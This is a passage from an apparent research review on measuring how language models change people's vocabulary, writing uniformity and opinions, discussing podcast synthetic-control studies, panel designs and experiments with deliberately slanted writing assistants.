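Chat logs cover longer periods, but researchers have to follow individuals through them rather than compare one month's messages with another's. In the Copilot logs that Hicke and Tomlinson analysed, the average number of messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold across all users in six months. Among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days, however, the average fell as they kept using it. Both trends could occur because later arrivals behaved differently from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson confirmed this by looking at people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, and so had little time to change.

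Following individuals can also show that they are becoming more like their earlier selves. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the phrasing of a user's requests differed from that of the same user's previous sessions. After 15 to 20 sessions, this difference had fallen to 20–30% of its starting value. The differences between users didn't fall in the same way, so people had developed their own habits rather than shared ones. This is mild evidence against homogenisation, but only in how people word requests to a chatbot.

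Doshi and Li come closer to studying people's ordinary writing by comparing public messages that 2,100 users of the chat platform Discord wrote before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each user, they calculated the change in the perplexity gap and in six other features, including sentence length and the use of first-person pronouns. A clustering algorithm found three groups. In one, made up of 18% of users, writing became more typical of the period after ChatGPT, as measured by the perplexity gap. Another 21% stayed the same or moved the other way. The largest group, 41%, changed moderately in style and wrote more about AI. The remaining 20% did not fit any group.

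To check that style had changed within authors, Doshi and Li fitted a fixed-effects regression:

$$y_{it} = \beta\,\text{Post}_t + \gamma\,\text{len}_{it} + \delta_c + \alpha_i + \epsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is a feature of author $i$'s writing at time $t$, and Post is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before it. The other terms control for the length of the text, the type of Discord server ($\delta_c$) and the author's usual style ($\alpha_i$). Because each author has a separate $\alpha_i$, a formal writer who joins Discord in 2023 can't raise $\beta$ just by being formal, which avoids the problem of new arrivals that Hicke and Tomlinson found.

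However, $\beta$ includes everything that changed after November 2022. Doshi and Li didn't know who used AI, so their regression treats someone who never opened ChatGPT the same as a daily user. They removed messages with obvious signs of machine writing, but some of the rest may still have been copied from a model or edited by one. Since every author's messages vary, some authors would seem to move toward the model and others away from it by chance, even if nobody had changed. Repeating the clustering with a false release date, such as the end of 2021, would show how large these groups are when ChatGPT can't be responsible.

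The timing of the samples also matters in this study. The average perplexity gap on Discord rose 23% by mid-2023 and then fell 18% from its peak, ending almost where it started ($1.23 \times 0.82 \approx 1.01$). Doshi and Li suggest that people began to avoid a style that others had come to associate with AI. A researcher who compared only the first and last samples would have found almost no change.

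### Designing a panel

None of these studies repeatedly scored the same people's unaided language against a model's output while also controlling how much they used the model. A panel, which takes the same measurements from the same people on several dates, could do this. The following design lasts 20 weeks:

| Phase | Model group | Comparison group | Unaided samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, weeks 1–4 | No chatbot | No chatbot | Three, spread over the phase |
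| Exposure, weeks 5–16 | 20 minutes a day of set tasks with the model | The same tasks without a model | After three days, then every two weeks |
| Withdrawal, weeks 17–20 | No chatbot | No chatbot | After 1, 7 and 28 days |

The researchers assign people to the groups at random after the baseline. They should recruit light users, who are more likely to agree to avoid other chatbots for 20 weeks, and regularly ask them whether they have used any. Akbulut and colleagues asked about outside use and found that accounting for it did not change their results.

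Three baseline samples show how much a person's score varies before exposure to the model and whether it was already rising. During the exposure phase, participants give each sample before that day's session, so at least a night has passed since the previous session. The researchers take one sample early because habits may form within the first few sessions. Each sample includes a 500-word text, written in a window that records typing and blocks pasting, and a few minutes of unscripted speech. The researchers rotate the topics and score every sample against the same frozen reference.

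A mixed-effects model can then estimate both the average change and how much people differ from it. For person $i$'s $j$-th sample, on topic $k$, the equation is

$$S_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_i + \beta_2 w_{ij} + \beta_3 A_i w_{ij} + \beta_4 v_{ij} + \beta_5 A_i v_{ij} + q_k + u_{0i} + u_{1i} w_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the resemblance score, and $A_i$ is 1 for the model group and 0 for the comparison group. $w_{ij}$ counts completed weeks of the exposure phase, so it is 0 during the baseline and stays at 12 during withdrawal. $v_{ij}$ counts weeks since withdrawal began. $q_k$ accounts for topics that make everyone write more like a model, $u_{0i}$ accounts for the person's usual score, and $u_{1i}$ accounts for how much faster or slower than average that person changes. $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error.

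Drift is $\beta_3$ per week of exposure, because $\beta_2$ accounts for changes that both groups share. If $\beta_3$ is 0.005, twelve weeks produce a drift of 0.06. If $\beta_5$, the effect of stopping, is −0.005 per week, the drift falls by a third, to 0.04, over four weeks without the model. A fall to zero within a day or two would suggest that daily sessions had kept renewing a short-lived effect.

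The equation assumes that scores change linearly. If people take up most of the model's habits in the first week and then stop, $\beta_3$ will average that early change over the whole phase. The researchers should also fit a version with a separate term for each sampling date and plot the difference between the groups at each date.

The spread of $u_{1i}$ shows whether a small average hides large changes in opposite directions, as Doshi and Li's results suggest it might. For example, if the model group's scores rise by 0.005 a week on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between people, about 31% of its members are moving away from the model. Some of that variation would exist without a chatbot, so the researchers should estimate the spread separately for each group and compare them.

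The researchers can also use the random synonyms from the picture game in the panel. They could instruct the model to prefer "begin", "assist" and "purchase" with half of the model group, and "start", "help" and "buy" with the other half. If people in the first half later use "begin" in 40% of the cases where "begin" or "start" would fit, and people in the second half in 34%, the 6-point difference comes from the model's choice of words. Nobody has to give up chatbots for this comparison, so it could run for much longer than 20 weeks. It would show how long borrowed words last, but not how far people have moved toward the model's default style. The researchers should tell participants about the manipulation afterwards.

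### How many people to recruit

For a simple comparison of the change in two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest drift worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's changes. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting that drift at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.05, that a single sample's score varies by 0.15 from one occasion to the next, and that people's true changes vary by 0.10. With one sample before and one after, $\sigma^2 = 2 \times 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.055$, and each group needs 462 people. With three samples on each side, $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.025, and 210 people are enough. Collecting still more samples helps less and less, because they don't reduce the true differences between people.

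Three 500-word texts from each of 210 people come to only 315,000 words, about half of what it takes to detect a small change in marker words. Studies that test several outcomes also need more people, because they need a stricter threshold to avoid false positives. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations after correcting for multiple outcomes, while the formula above would give 233.

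These are the numbers needed at the end of the study, and many people will leave before then. In the Google DeepMind trial, 9.75% of those who completed the first session had dropped out by the fifth day. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people to talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks and kept 76% of them. If a panel kept 76% of its remaining members every four weeks, only about a quarter would be left after 20 weeks. Actual retention may be better, since the least committed people tend to leave early, but a researcher who needs 210 people per group should recruit well over 300.

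### Dropouts and practice

Dropouts can bias the result even if both groups lose the same number of people. Suppose half of a 100-person model group drifts by 0.10 and the other half doesn't change, so the average is 0.05. If 20 of those who didn't change get tired of the model and leave, the average among the remaining 80 is 0.0625. The comparison group may also lose 20 people, but for reasons unrelated to their writing. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout rates between their three groups, which is reassuring but can't rule out this problem.

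When people drop out, a mixed-effects model helps because it still uses their earlier samples. Its estimates remain reliable if leaving depends only on recorded data, such as earlier scores, but not if people leave because of a change that no sample has captured yet. The best remedy is to pay people who quit the daily sessions to give the remaining samples. If some still refuse, the researchers can recalculate the drift assuming that none of them changed, and check whether the conclusion holds.

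Repeated testing can also change how people write. By the tenth sample, a participant may write longer and more orderly texts because she knows what to expect, or she may rush because she is bored. Since both groups give samples on the same schedule, comparing them removes this effect if it is equally strong in both. A study could also include a small third group that gives samples only at the beginning and the end. The difference between its final scores and the comparison group's would show how much the repeated testing changed people's writing.

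Participants who guess the purpose of the study may avoid words they associate with AI, so the set tasks should have a plausible purpose of their own, such as planning meals or learning about a period of history. At the end, researchers can ask what people thought the study was about and check whether those who guessed correctly changed less.

Experience with other chatbots also complicates measurement. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, all participants already had an AI companion, and their opinion of it strongly predicted their opinion of the new chatbot. Language habits may transfer too. Someone who has used a rival product for a year may already score high at baseline and have little room to converge further, so researchers should record which models participants have used and how much.

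A panel of light users can't show the effects of years of heavy use. Researchers could recruit a separate panel of heavy users and randomly assign half of them to stop for a month. If the unaided scores of those who stopped fell relative to the others', some of their resemblance to the model must have depended on continued use. If the scores didn't fall, heavy use might have changed them permanently or not at all.

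## Detecting a shift in a whole population

A panel that starts now can't include samples from before ChatGPT's release, but many recordings and texts from that time survive. Researchers can use them to check whether a whole population's language moved toward ChatGPT's after its release, though they usually can't tell who used a model or how much.

### Why speech is better evidence than writing

Unlike a writer, a person in an unscripted conversation can't paste in a chatbot's words or accept its edits. Prepared speech falls between writing and unscripted conversation. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours had become more common in the 360,445 academic talks they analysed on YouTube, but some of the lecturers may have been reading notes that ChatGPT wrote.

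The July 2026 version of their study therefore relies mainly on podcasts. From 1.4 million English-language episodes published between 2017 and April 2026, the researchers selected those in which at least two people took turns speaking. They then trained a classifier on 399 episodes that three people had rated for how scripted they sounded, based on hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections. The classifier was about 90% accurate, and 824,634 episodes passed.

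Two further precautions would be useful in any study of this kind. The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software, because YouTube's transcripts showed a sudden rise in "um" around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. They also had a language model check the meaning of each target word in context, so that mentions of Taylor Swift would not be counted as uses of "swift".

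However, the screening can miss scripted speech. The classifier judged only about 12 minutes from the middle of each episode, but episodes average 54 minutes, and a word counted if it occurred anywhere in the transcript. If a host read out an introduction that ChatGPT wrote, promising to "delve into" a topic, and then chatted freely for an hour, the episode would pass as spontaneous and count as a use of "delve". Repeating the analysis on the middle sections alone would show how much this affects the results.

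### Building a comparison for each word

A word can become more common for many reasons, so a researcher needs to estimate how common it would have been without ChatGPT. No English-speaking population went without ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues compared words with other words. They used the synthetic control method, which economists developed to study a policy's effect on a single state by comparing that state with a weighted mixture of other states.

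Let $y_{w,t}$ be the logarithm (base 10) of the share of episodes in month $t$ that contain word $w$. The synthetic control for that word is

$$\hat y_{w,t} = \sum_j \omega_j\, y_{j,t}, \qquad \omega_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \omega_j = 1$$

where the words $j$ are called donors and $\omega_j$ are their weights. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced the word's frequency over the six years before ChatGPT's release, then kept those weights fixed and used the donors' later frequencies to predict what the word would have done next.

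They chose donors in three steps. First, they excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the target. If people who took up "delve" said "explore" less often, a control containing "explore" would fall, and the gap between "delve" and the control would include the same switch twice. Next, they kept only words with preference scores near zero, meaning that the model neither favours nor avoids them. From these, they took the 100 words whose earlier frequencies were closest to the target's. For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, five donors carry 82% of the weight: "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars". These words can be unrelated to "delve" as long as their frequencies moved with it before the release and would have continued to do so had there been no release.

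### The rise and fall of "delve"

By 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than its synthetic control. The other categories differed:

| Podcasts | Gap 13–18 months after release (95% interval) | Gap from November 2025 to April 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
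| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

To check whether the first gap could be a fluke, the researchers gave each of the 100 donors its own synthetic control, as if ChatGPT had favoured it too. For every word, they divided the average squared gap after the release by the average squared gap before it. "Delve" had a larger ratio than any donor, so the p-value is $1/101 \approx 0.01$, the lowest this test can produce. The rise was about the same when they excluded the ten shows that used the word most.

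Sports podcasts showed no rise, which fits the idea that the word spread first among people who read a lot of ChatGPT's output. But the interval for sports is wide enough to include a rise of 40%, so the evidence that sports differed from science and technology is weaker than it appears from the two estimates alone.

The gap peaked around mid-2024 and then closed. By that time newspapers and social media had made "delve" famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models were using it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve", because reduced exposure alone should bring a word back to its old frequency but not below it. The figures for late 2025 and early 2026 support this only modestly. In science and technology, the interval includes zero. The only clear fall is in the sample of all categories, where "delve" had not clearly risen. That fall could still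 reflect avoidance, since people can avoid a word they never took up. But the control had been running for three years by then, so the fall could also have appeared because its donors drifted for unrelated reasons.

Not every word followed this path. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their synthetic controls.

### Testing the whole vocabulary

"Delve" was already notorious when the study began, so a stronger test is whether the model's other favourites rose too. Yakura and colleagues calculated the gap $\Delta_{w,t} = y_{w,t} - \hat y_{w,t}$ for 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts and fitted a change-point regression to each:

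$$\Delta_{w,t} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{pre}}\,t + \beta_{\text{post}}\,d_t\,(t - T) + \epsilon_t$$

Here $t$ is time in years, $T$ is the date of ChatGPT's release, and $d_t$ is 0 before that date and 1 after it. $\alpha$ is the starting level and $\epsilon_t$ is the error. The gap's slope is $\beta_{\text{pre}}$ before the release and $\beta_{\text{pre}} + \beta_{\text{post}}$ after it, so $\beta_{\text{post}}$ measures how much growth in the word's use sped up relative to its control. The regression stops 18 months after the release, before the free version of ChatGPT moved to a newer model.

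Of the 36 words with the highest preference scores, 28 sped up (13 clearly) and eight slowed down (two clearly). The average $\beta_{\text{post}}$ was 0.030, so after 18 months a typical word was about 11% more common than its earlier trend implied ($10^{0.030 \times 1.5} \approx 1.11$). The median word peaked about 50% above its control, but that figure is measured at each word's highest point.

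The effect depended on the model's preferences. It was weaker for words with lower scores, and when the researchers shuffled the scores among the words, the average for the top 36 rarely exceeded 0.013. Words the model avoids did not become less common, so people seem to have adopted some of its vocabulary without giving up much of their own.

Ranking words by how much their use changed, ignoring the scores, gives a very different list. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" fell the most as COVID-19 faded from the news, and "gpu" and "python" rose with interest in machine learning. Researchers who started with the fastest-rising words and then looked for a link to ChatGPT could easily mistake a change of subject for a change of style.

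Yakura and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 28 false release dates, all earlier than ChatGPT's real one. The average slope for the top 36 words was 0.0004 across the false dates. At the real date it was 0.033 by the simpler calculation they used for this test, and it peaked at 0.042 for September 2023. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT had merely picked up words that were already becoming more common. However, the false dates are a month apart and each uses 18 months of later data, so the data overlap heavily and provide much less evidence than 28 independent tests would.

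### If the donor words changed too

The synthetic control is valid only if ChatGPT's release didn't change how often people use the donor words. Yakura and colleagues can't guarantee this, because a chatbot that writes for hundreds of millions of people might affect all of their vocabulary. Choosing donor words that the model uses about as often as people do makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

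If the assumption fails, the estimate could be too high or too low. Suppose ChatGPT made "delve" 50% more common and its donors 10% more common. The estimated rise would be only 36% ($1.50/1.10 \approx 1.36$). If ChatGPT had instead made the donors 10% less common, the estimate would be 67%. The researchers point out that a gap between favoured and neutral words would still reflect the model's preferences. This supports the conclusion that ChatGPT influenced speech, but the estimated size of the effect could still be wrong.

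Donors can also change for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. For example, "dose" has a weight of 20% in the control for "delve", and people may have said it less as talk of vaccination died down. A 20% fall in "dose" would lower the control by about 4%, far too little to explain a gap of 44%. When the researchers changed how they chose or weighted the donors, the p-value for "delve" rose to between 0.04 and 0.09. The 0.09 came from a version with ten donors, where it is the lowest possible value.

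### Model-style words in writing

The same words rose far more in writing than in speech. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) studied 56,878 essays from a free online course on the ethics of AI, whose essay questions stayed the same throughout. "Delve" and "foster" were more than ten times as common in essays written at least a year after ChatGPT's release as in those written before it. In papers from the CHI computing conference, Kosch and colleagues found that "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2026.

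These are counts per word, whereas the podcast study counted episodes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a ninefold or tenfold rise in writing beside a 44% rise in speech suggests that models directly produced most of the new uses in writing. The figures for "underscore" also suggest this. It became about ten times as common in CHI papers between 2022 and 2026, but was one of only two words in the top 36 that clearly slowed down in podcasts. "Showcase" became less common in CHI papers after 2024 but stayed at its higher level in podcasts, as we might expect if some speakers had adopted it into their own vocabulary.

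The average length of the student essays jumped around March 2023. Essays from before the release averaged 151 words and punctuation marks, and those from a year or more after it averaged 230. Habits rarely change that abruptly, and Leppänen and colleagues suspect that many students had begun to submit text that a model had at least partly written. They leave open whether some students had also picked up the model's vocabulary while using it to learn English.

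Kosch and colleagues ruled out the possibility that "delve" had become more common only because papers about language models quoted the models' output. In 2024, the word was almost as common in papers that never mentioned language models (0.59 per 10,000 words) as in those that did (0.76). But this comparison can't show whether researchers' own writing habits had changed or they had used a model to polish their papers.

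Written records also contain more and more text written or edited with AI. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on 490,000 English-language web pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages in the latest sample, and on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake.

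Word lists go out of date on the web too. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of a set of AI-typical words rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024. It was still 26 in early 2026, although over those two years the share of .com pages the detector flagged had risen from 3.8% to 9.4% and em dashes had become twice as common.

### Whether writing became more uniform

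Studies seem to disagree about whether a population's language is also becoming more uniform. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 30,000 news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. Words typical of language models rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text, a much larger difference than between random halves of the same year's articles. But two of three measures of lexical diversity hardly changed, and the third rose. With only two dates, the comparison can't show whether the increase in model-typical words began before ChatGPT, and the researchers couldn't tell which articles a model had helped to write.

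In the student essays, by contrast, lexical diversity fell. Leppänen and colleagues measured it by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which dropped from 0.617 to 0.577. This ratio falls as texts get longer, because writers repeat common words, and the essays had become about 50% longer, so length alone may explain the drop. Kosch and colleagues used a measure that accounts for length and found that the vocabulary of CHI papers became 19% more varied between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026.

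None of these measures detects homogenisation, because they describe variety within a text rather than differences between texts. An essay with 150 different words gets the same score whether or not every other student used the same 150 words.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) scored texts for the complexity of their writing. They calculated the monthly variance in scores among stories on Reddit, local news articles on Patch and computer science abstracts on arXiv. The variance declined on all three sites after ChatGPT's release. On arXiv it had already been falling, but it then fell nearly three times as fast.

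To link the decline to AI, the team used a detector to estimate the monthly share of AI-written texts. They then ran Granger causality tests, which check whether adding past values of one series predicts a second series better than the second's past values alone. The share of AI text helped predict later variance on Reddit and arXiv, but not on Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used 20 months of past values from a series only 83 months long. A Granger test also can't rule out a third factor that affects both series at different times.

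Even if AI caused the decline, people's own writing habits may not have changed. When Sourati and colleagues had models polish human-written texts, the variance of writing complexity fell by 21–50%, depending on the model and the kind of text. If enough people pasted in polished drafts, that alone would produce the decline.

Kosch and colleagues present their results as evidence against this kind of homogenisation, but most of their measures concern variety within individual papers. For their most direct comparison between papers, they count four-word phrases that occur in at least two of 25 sampled papers. The share of such phrases stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% in the 2010s, rose to 0.42–0.45% in 2021–2025 and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three years before any CHI author could have used ChatGPT, so anyone comparing only 2020 with 2024 would have attributed it to the wrong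 cause. An early version of the count was wrong because it included the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for 2020.

Other signs of uniformity also predate chatbots. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to guess authors' native languages from the English abstracts of research papers. The better classifier was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63% of the time for those from 2023–2025. Most of the decline had already appeared in papers from 2016–2022, when machine translation was improving, and the later drop could easily be due to chance.

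Of these studies, only the one on podcasts can largely separate changed habits from pasted text. Written records from supervised settings could also do so. Fitterer and colleagues suggest comparing writing from before language models with new texts that people write without a model under controlled conditions. Handwritten examination essays might provide both sets of texts, if the questions and candidates were similar enough from year to year.

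### Which people changed

Even a perfect measurement of unscripted speech would not show that the people who use ChatGPT are the ones who changed. Suppose "delve" appeared in 2% of episodes before the release and 2.88% afterwards, an increase of 44%. Several different changes would produce these figures:

- Half of the speakers use ChatGPT and now say "delve" in 3.76% of their episodes, while the others haven't changed.
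- Everybody has moved to 2.88%, and non-users have picked the word up from articles, colleagues and other podcasts.
- Nobody has changed, but 11% of episodes now come from new speakers who have always said "delve" in 10% of their episodes.

Yakura and colleagues removed the ten shows that used "delve" most, which keeps a few enthusiasts from skewing the result but does not rule out a gradual turnover of speakers. Turnover is a larger problem at CHI, which published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, so many of the later papers must have had new authors. Comparing the same hosts or authors before and after the release would rule out the third explanation but would not help choose between the first two.

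Language models could plausibly influence people who don't use them. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the work by Sourati and colleagues, said in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that non-users also start to write like the models because they want their writing to seem powerful. His team can't test this with its data, which don't show who used a model. If he is right, a population study will include this indirect influence, which a comparison of users with non-users leaves out. However, it won't show which people the model influenced or how.

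Podcasts could help answer that question too, because their archives contain hours of unaided speech by the same people from before 2022. A researcher could ask long-running hosts when they started using chatbots and how much they use them, then compare how the speech of heavy users, light users and non-users changed. The hosts would still have chosen how much to use chatbots, and they might misremember their use, but the earlier recordings would show whether the groups' speech was already diverging before ChatGPT existed.

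## Measuring opinion change caused by writing assistants

Writing assistants suggest the next few words or sentences while a person types, as Gmail and many word processors do. Population records rarely show who used a model, but a researcher who builds an assistant can randomly assign who gets it and which side of an argument its suggestions favour. A person who writes with slanted suggestions may produce a text that argues for the side they favour, change their own opinion, or both.

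### The standard experiment

Researchers ask volunteers to write a short essay on a question and randomly assign them to three groups. One group writes with an assistant that favours one side, another with an assistant that favours the opposite side, and the third with no assistant. Independent judges, who ideally don't know which group each writer was in, decide which side each sentence supports. After writing, the volunteers answer a survey about their own opinion without an assistant. They also say what they noticed about the suggestions and what they think the study was about.

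Researchers need to measure a writer's opinion separately from the essay because the assistant may have written part of the essay. Suppose judges score a sentence 1 if it says that social media is good for society, −1 if it says the opposite and 0 otherwise. Without help, an undecided man would write one favourable sentence, one critical sentence and three neutral ones, for an average of 0. With a favourable assistant, he accepts two of its sentences in place of two neutral ones, and his essay scores 0.4, though his opinion may not have changed. Another writer might reject every suggestion and write the same essay she would have written without help, but her opinion might still change slightly.

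Two opposite slants are better than one. An assistant might affect opinions just by making people think longer about the topic, whichever side it favours. If $\bar A_{+}$ and $\bar A_{-}$ are the average survey answers of the groups whose assistants argued for and against, the effect of the slant itself is

$$\frac{\bar A_{+} - \bar A_{-}}{2}$$

and anything that both assistants do equally cancels out. The group without an assistant shows whether the two slants pull equally hard.

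It also helps to know what people thought beforehand. However, people who state an opinion just before writing may feel committed to it, and asking them afterwards what they used to think is unreliable. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked afterwards and found that the assistant had shifted these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. The safest choice is to ask several weeks earlier, mixed in with other questions.

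### One question about social media

Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 American adults reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. Of these, 508 had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured social media, 491 had one whose suggestions criticised it, and 507 had no assistant. The assistant was GPT-3 with a hidden instruction to explain why social media was good or bad, depending on the group. When writers argued strongly for the other side, the model tended to continue their argument, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

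A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key. Judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the endings it suggested for sentences the writer had already begun.

The researchers then had 500 judges rate the 9,223 sentences in the finished posts. Jakesch and colleagues give these results:

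| Group | Sentences calling social media good / bad | Survey answers: good for society / not good |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable assistant | 45% / 25% | 45% / 25% |
| No assistant | 28% / 36% | 35% / 33% |
| Critical assistant | 18% / 53% | 26% / 41% |

According to the paper, people who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. That figure is a ratio of odds from a logistic regression. The share of favourable sentences rose by a factor of 1.6, from 28% to 45%.

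Opinions moved less than the essays did. On the scale from −1 to 1, each assistant shifted the average essay by about 0.29. Scoring survey answers as 1, 0 or −1 gives the three groups averages of 0.20, 0.02 and −0.15, so the assistants shifted opinions by an average of $(0.20 + 0.15)/2 \approx 0.18$. Treating the essays as statements of opinion would have overstated the change by about two thirds. The gap is wider in standard deviations, at 0.5 for the essays and about 0.2 for the survey, because individual answers vary more than essay averages do.

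On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, wrote 25% jointly with the assistant, and accepted 11.5% whole from it. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while a tenth let the assistant write more than three quarters of their post.

Jakesch and colleagues compared writers by how long they spent, to check whether people had taken suggestions just to finish sooner. The assistant shifted the essay by 0.38 among writers who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Haste seems to explain some of the effect on the text but not all of it.

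Comparing people by how much help they accepted cannot show whether more exposure causes more opinion change, because people choose how much to accept, and they accept more when they agree. Writers whose views the assistant contradicted wrote 72% of their sentences without help, compared with 59% for writers whose views it supported. Even if an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media changed nobody's mind, the writers who accepted the most help would still give the most favourable survey answers, because many of them liked social media to begin with. A fair test has to randomise something that affects acceptance, such as how often suggestions appear, and then compare people by the frequency they were assigned.

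Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported, and 30% of those whose views it contradicted, disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Here too, self-reports are a poor guide to whom the model has influenced.

### More topics, and two warnings that failed

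Testing a single question that few people feel strongly about reveals little about political opinions. Some of the same researchers have since run two preregistered experiments on other topics, with 2,582 participants in total, and again found that opinions moved toward the assistant's position (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Science Advances).

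In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that favoured testing and suggested phrases of about 24 words, and the third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without help. The survey afterwards included questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

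On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. That is about 12% of the scale's range, compared with 9% in the social media experiment. Reading the list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested words.

That last result is less secure than the main one. The 30% selected themselves, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone is not a randomised comparison. If they resembled the writers in the social media experiment, they probably accepted little from the assistant because they disagreed with it, which would make its influence on them look smaller than it was. But they may also have differed in other ways, and this experiment did not measure participants' opinions beforehand to check.

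In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, then assigned each to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who used it moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Since each person gave an opinion before and after the task, existing differences between the groups can't explain the result.

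Participants were again largely unaware of the bias. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers had expected that pointing out the bias would protect people, as similar warnings sometimes do against misinformation. So in the second experiment they warned some participants before they wrote and told others about the bias right afterward. Neither message reduced the shift, as the senior author, Mor Naaman, also said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

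The later experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it could have missed a small reduction in the opinion change. The lack of a detected reduction still matters because researchers usually explain a deception at the end of a study and assume that this undoes any harm. Jakesch and colleagues wrote a careful follow-up that explained the experiment and linked to a neutral overview of the arguments, and 1,469 people completed it in a median of 109 seconds. The later result suggests that such an explanation may leave the changed opinion in place. Researchers should ask the opinion question again after the debriefing, which would also provide another measurement of how long the effect lasts.

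### How writing with an assistant could change a view

The simplest explanation is persuasion by content, but it seems incomplete, because reading the list of arguments changed opinions less than writing with the assistant did. Under this explanation, the assistant supplies arguments that the writer hadn't considered, and some of them are convincing. A chatbot would persuade in much the same way, except that it usually argues its case openly.

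However, the two groups may not have received the same content. The list is the same for everyone, whereas the assistant continues what each writer has just typed, so its arguments may be more relevant and may arrive when the writer is paying attention. A better comparison would pair each writer with a reader who sees the same suggestions at the same pace but writes about something else. If the readers' opinions moved as far as the writers', writing with the assistant would have no effect beyond that of reading its suggestions.

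Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the explanation that the content of the assistant's suggestions persuaded people. If the suggestions had gradually convinced them, their sentences should have moved further toward the assistant's side as they wrote, but the difference between groups stayed about the same from the first sentence to the last. This is weak evidence about opinions because the essays include text that the assistant wrote, which was just as slanted at the start as at the end. A writer's opinion could have changed gradually without the essay showing it.

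A second explanation is self-perception, in which people infer their views from what they have written. Someone with no firm opinion on fracking who finds that she has just written four sentences against it may conclude that she opposes it. A related idea is cognitive dissonance, in which a person notices that her essay doesn't match her opinion and adjusts the opinion she reports to remove the conflict. In both cases the assistant changes the opinion by changing the essay. This would explain why the list had less effect, since it put no words into anyone's essay.

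Self-perception could still explain why opinions moved among people who accepted no suggestions. They wrote every word of their essays, but they may have put the assistant's ideas into their own words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment and found that suggested topics turned up even in the sentences people wrote themselves. The opinion change in this group therefore rules out only the narrow version of the explanation, in which people come to believe sentences they have accepted. To test the broader version, judges could separately score the essays of those who accepted nothing. If these essays were no more slanted than the ones people wrote without the assistant, but the writers' opinions had still moved, self-perception couldn't be the reason.

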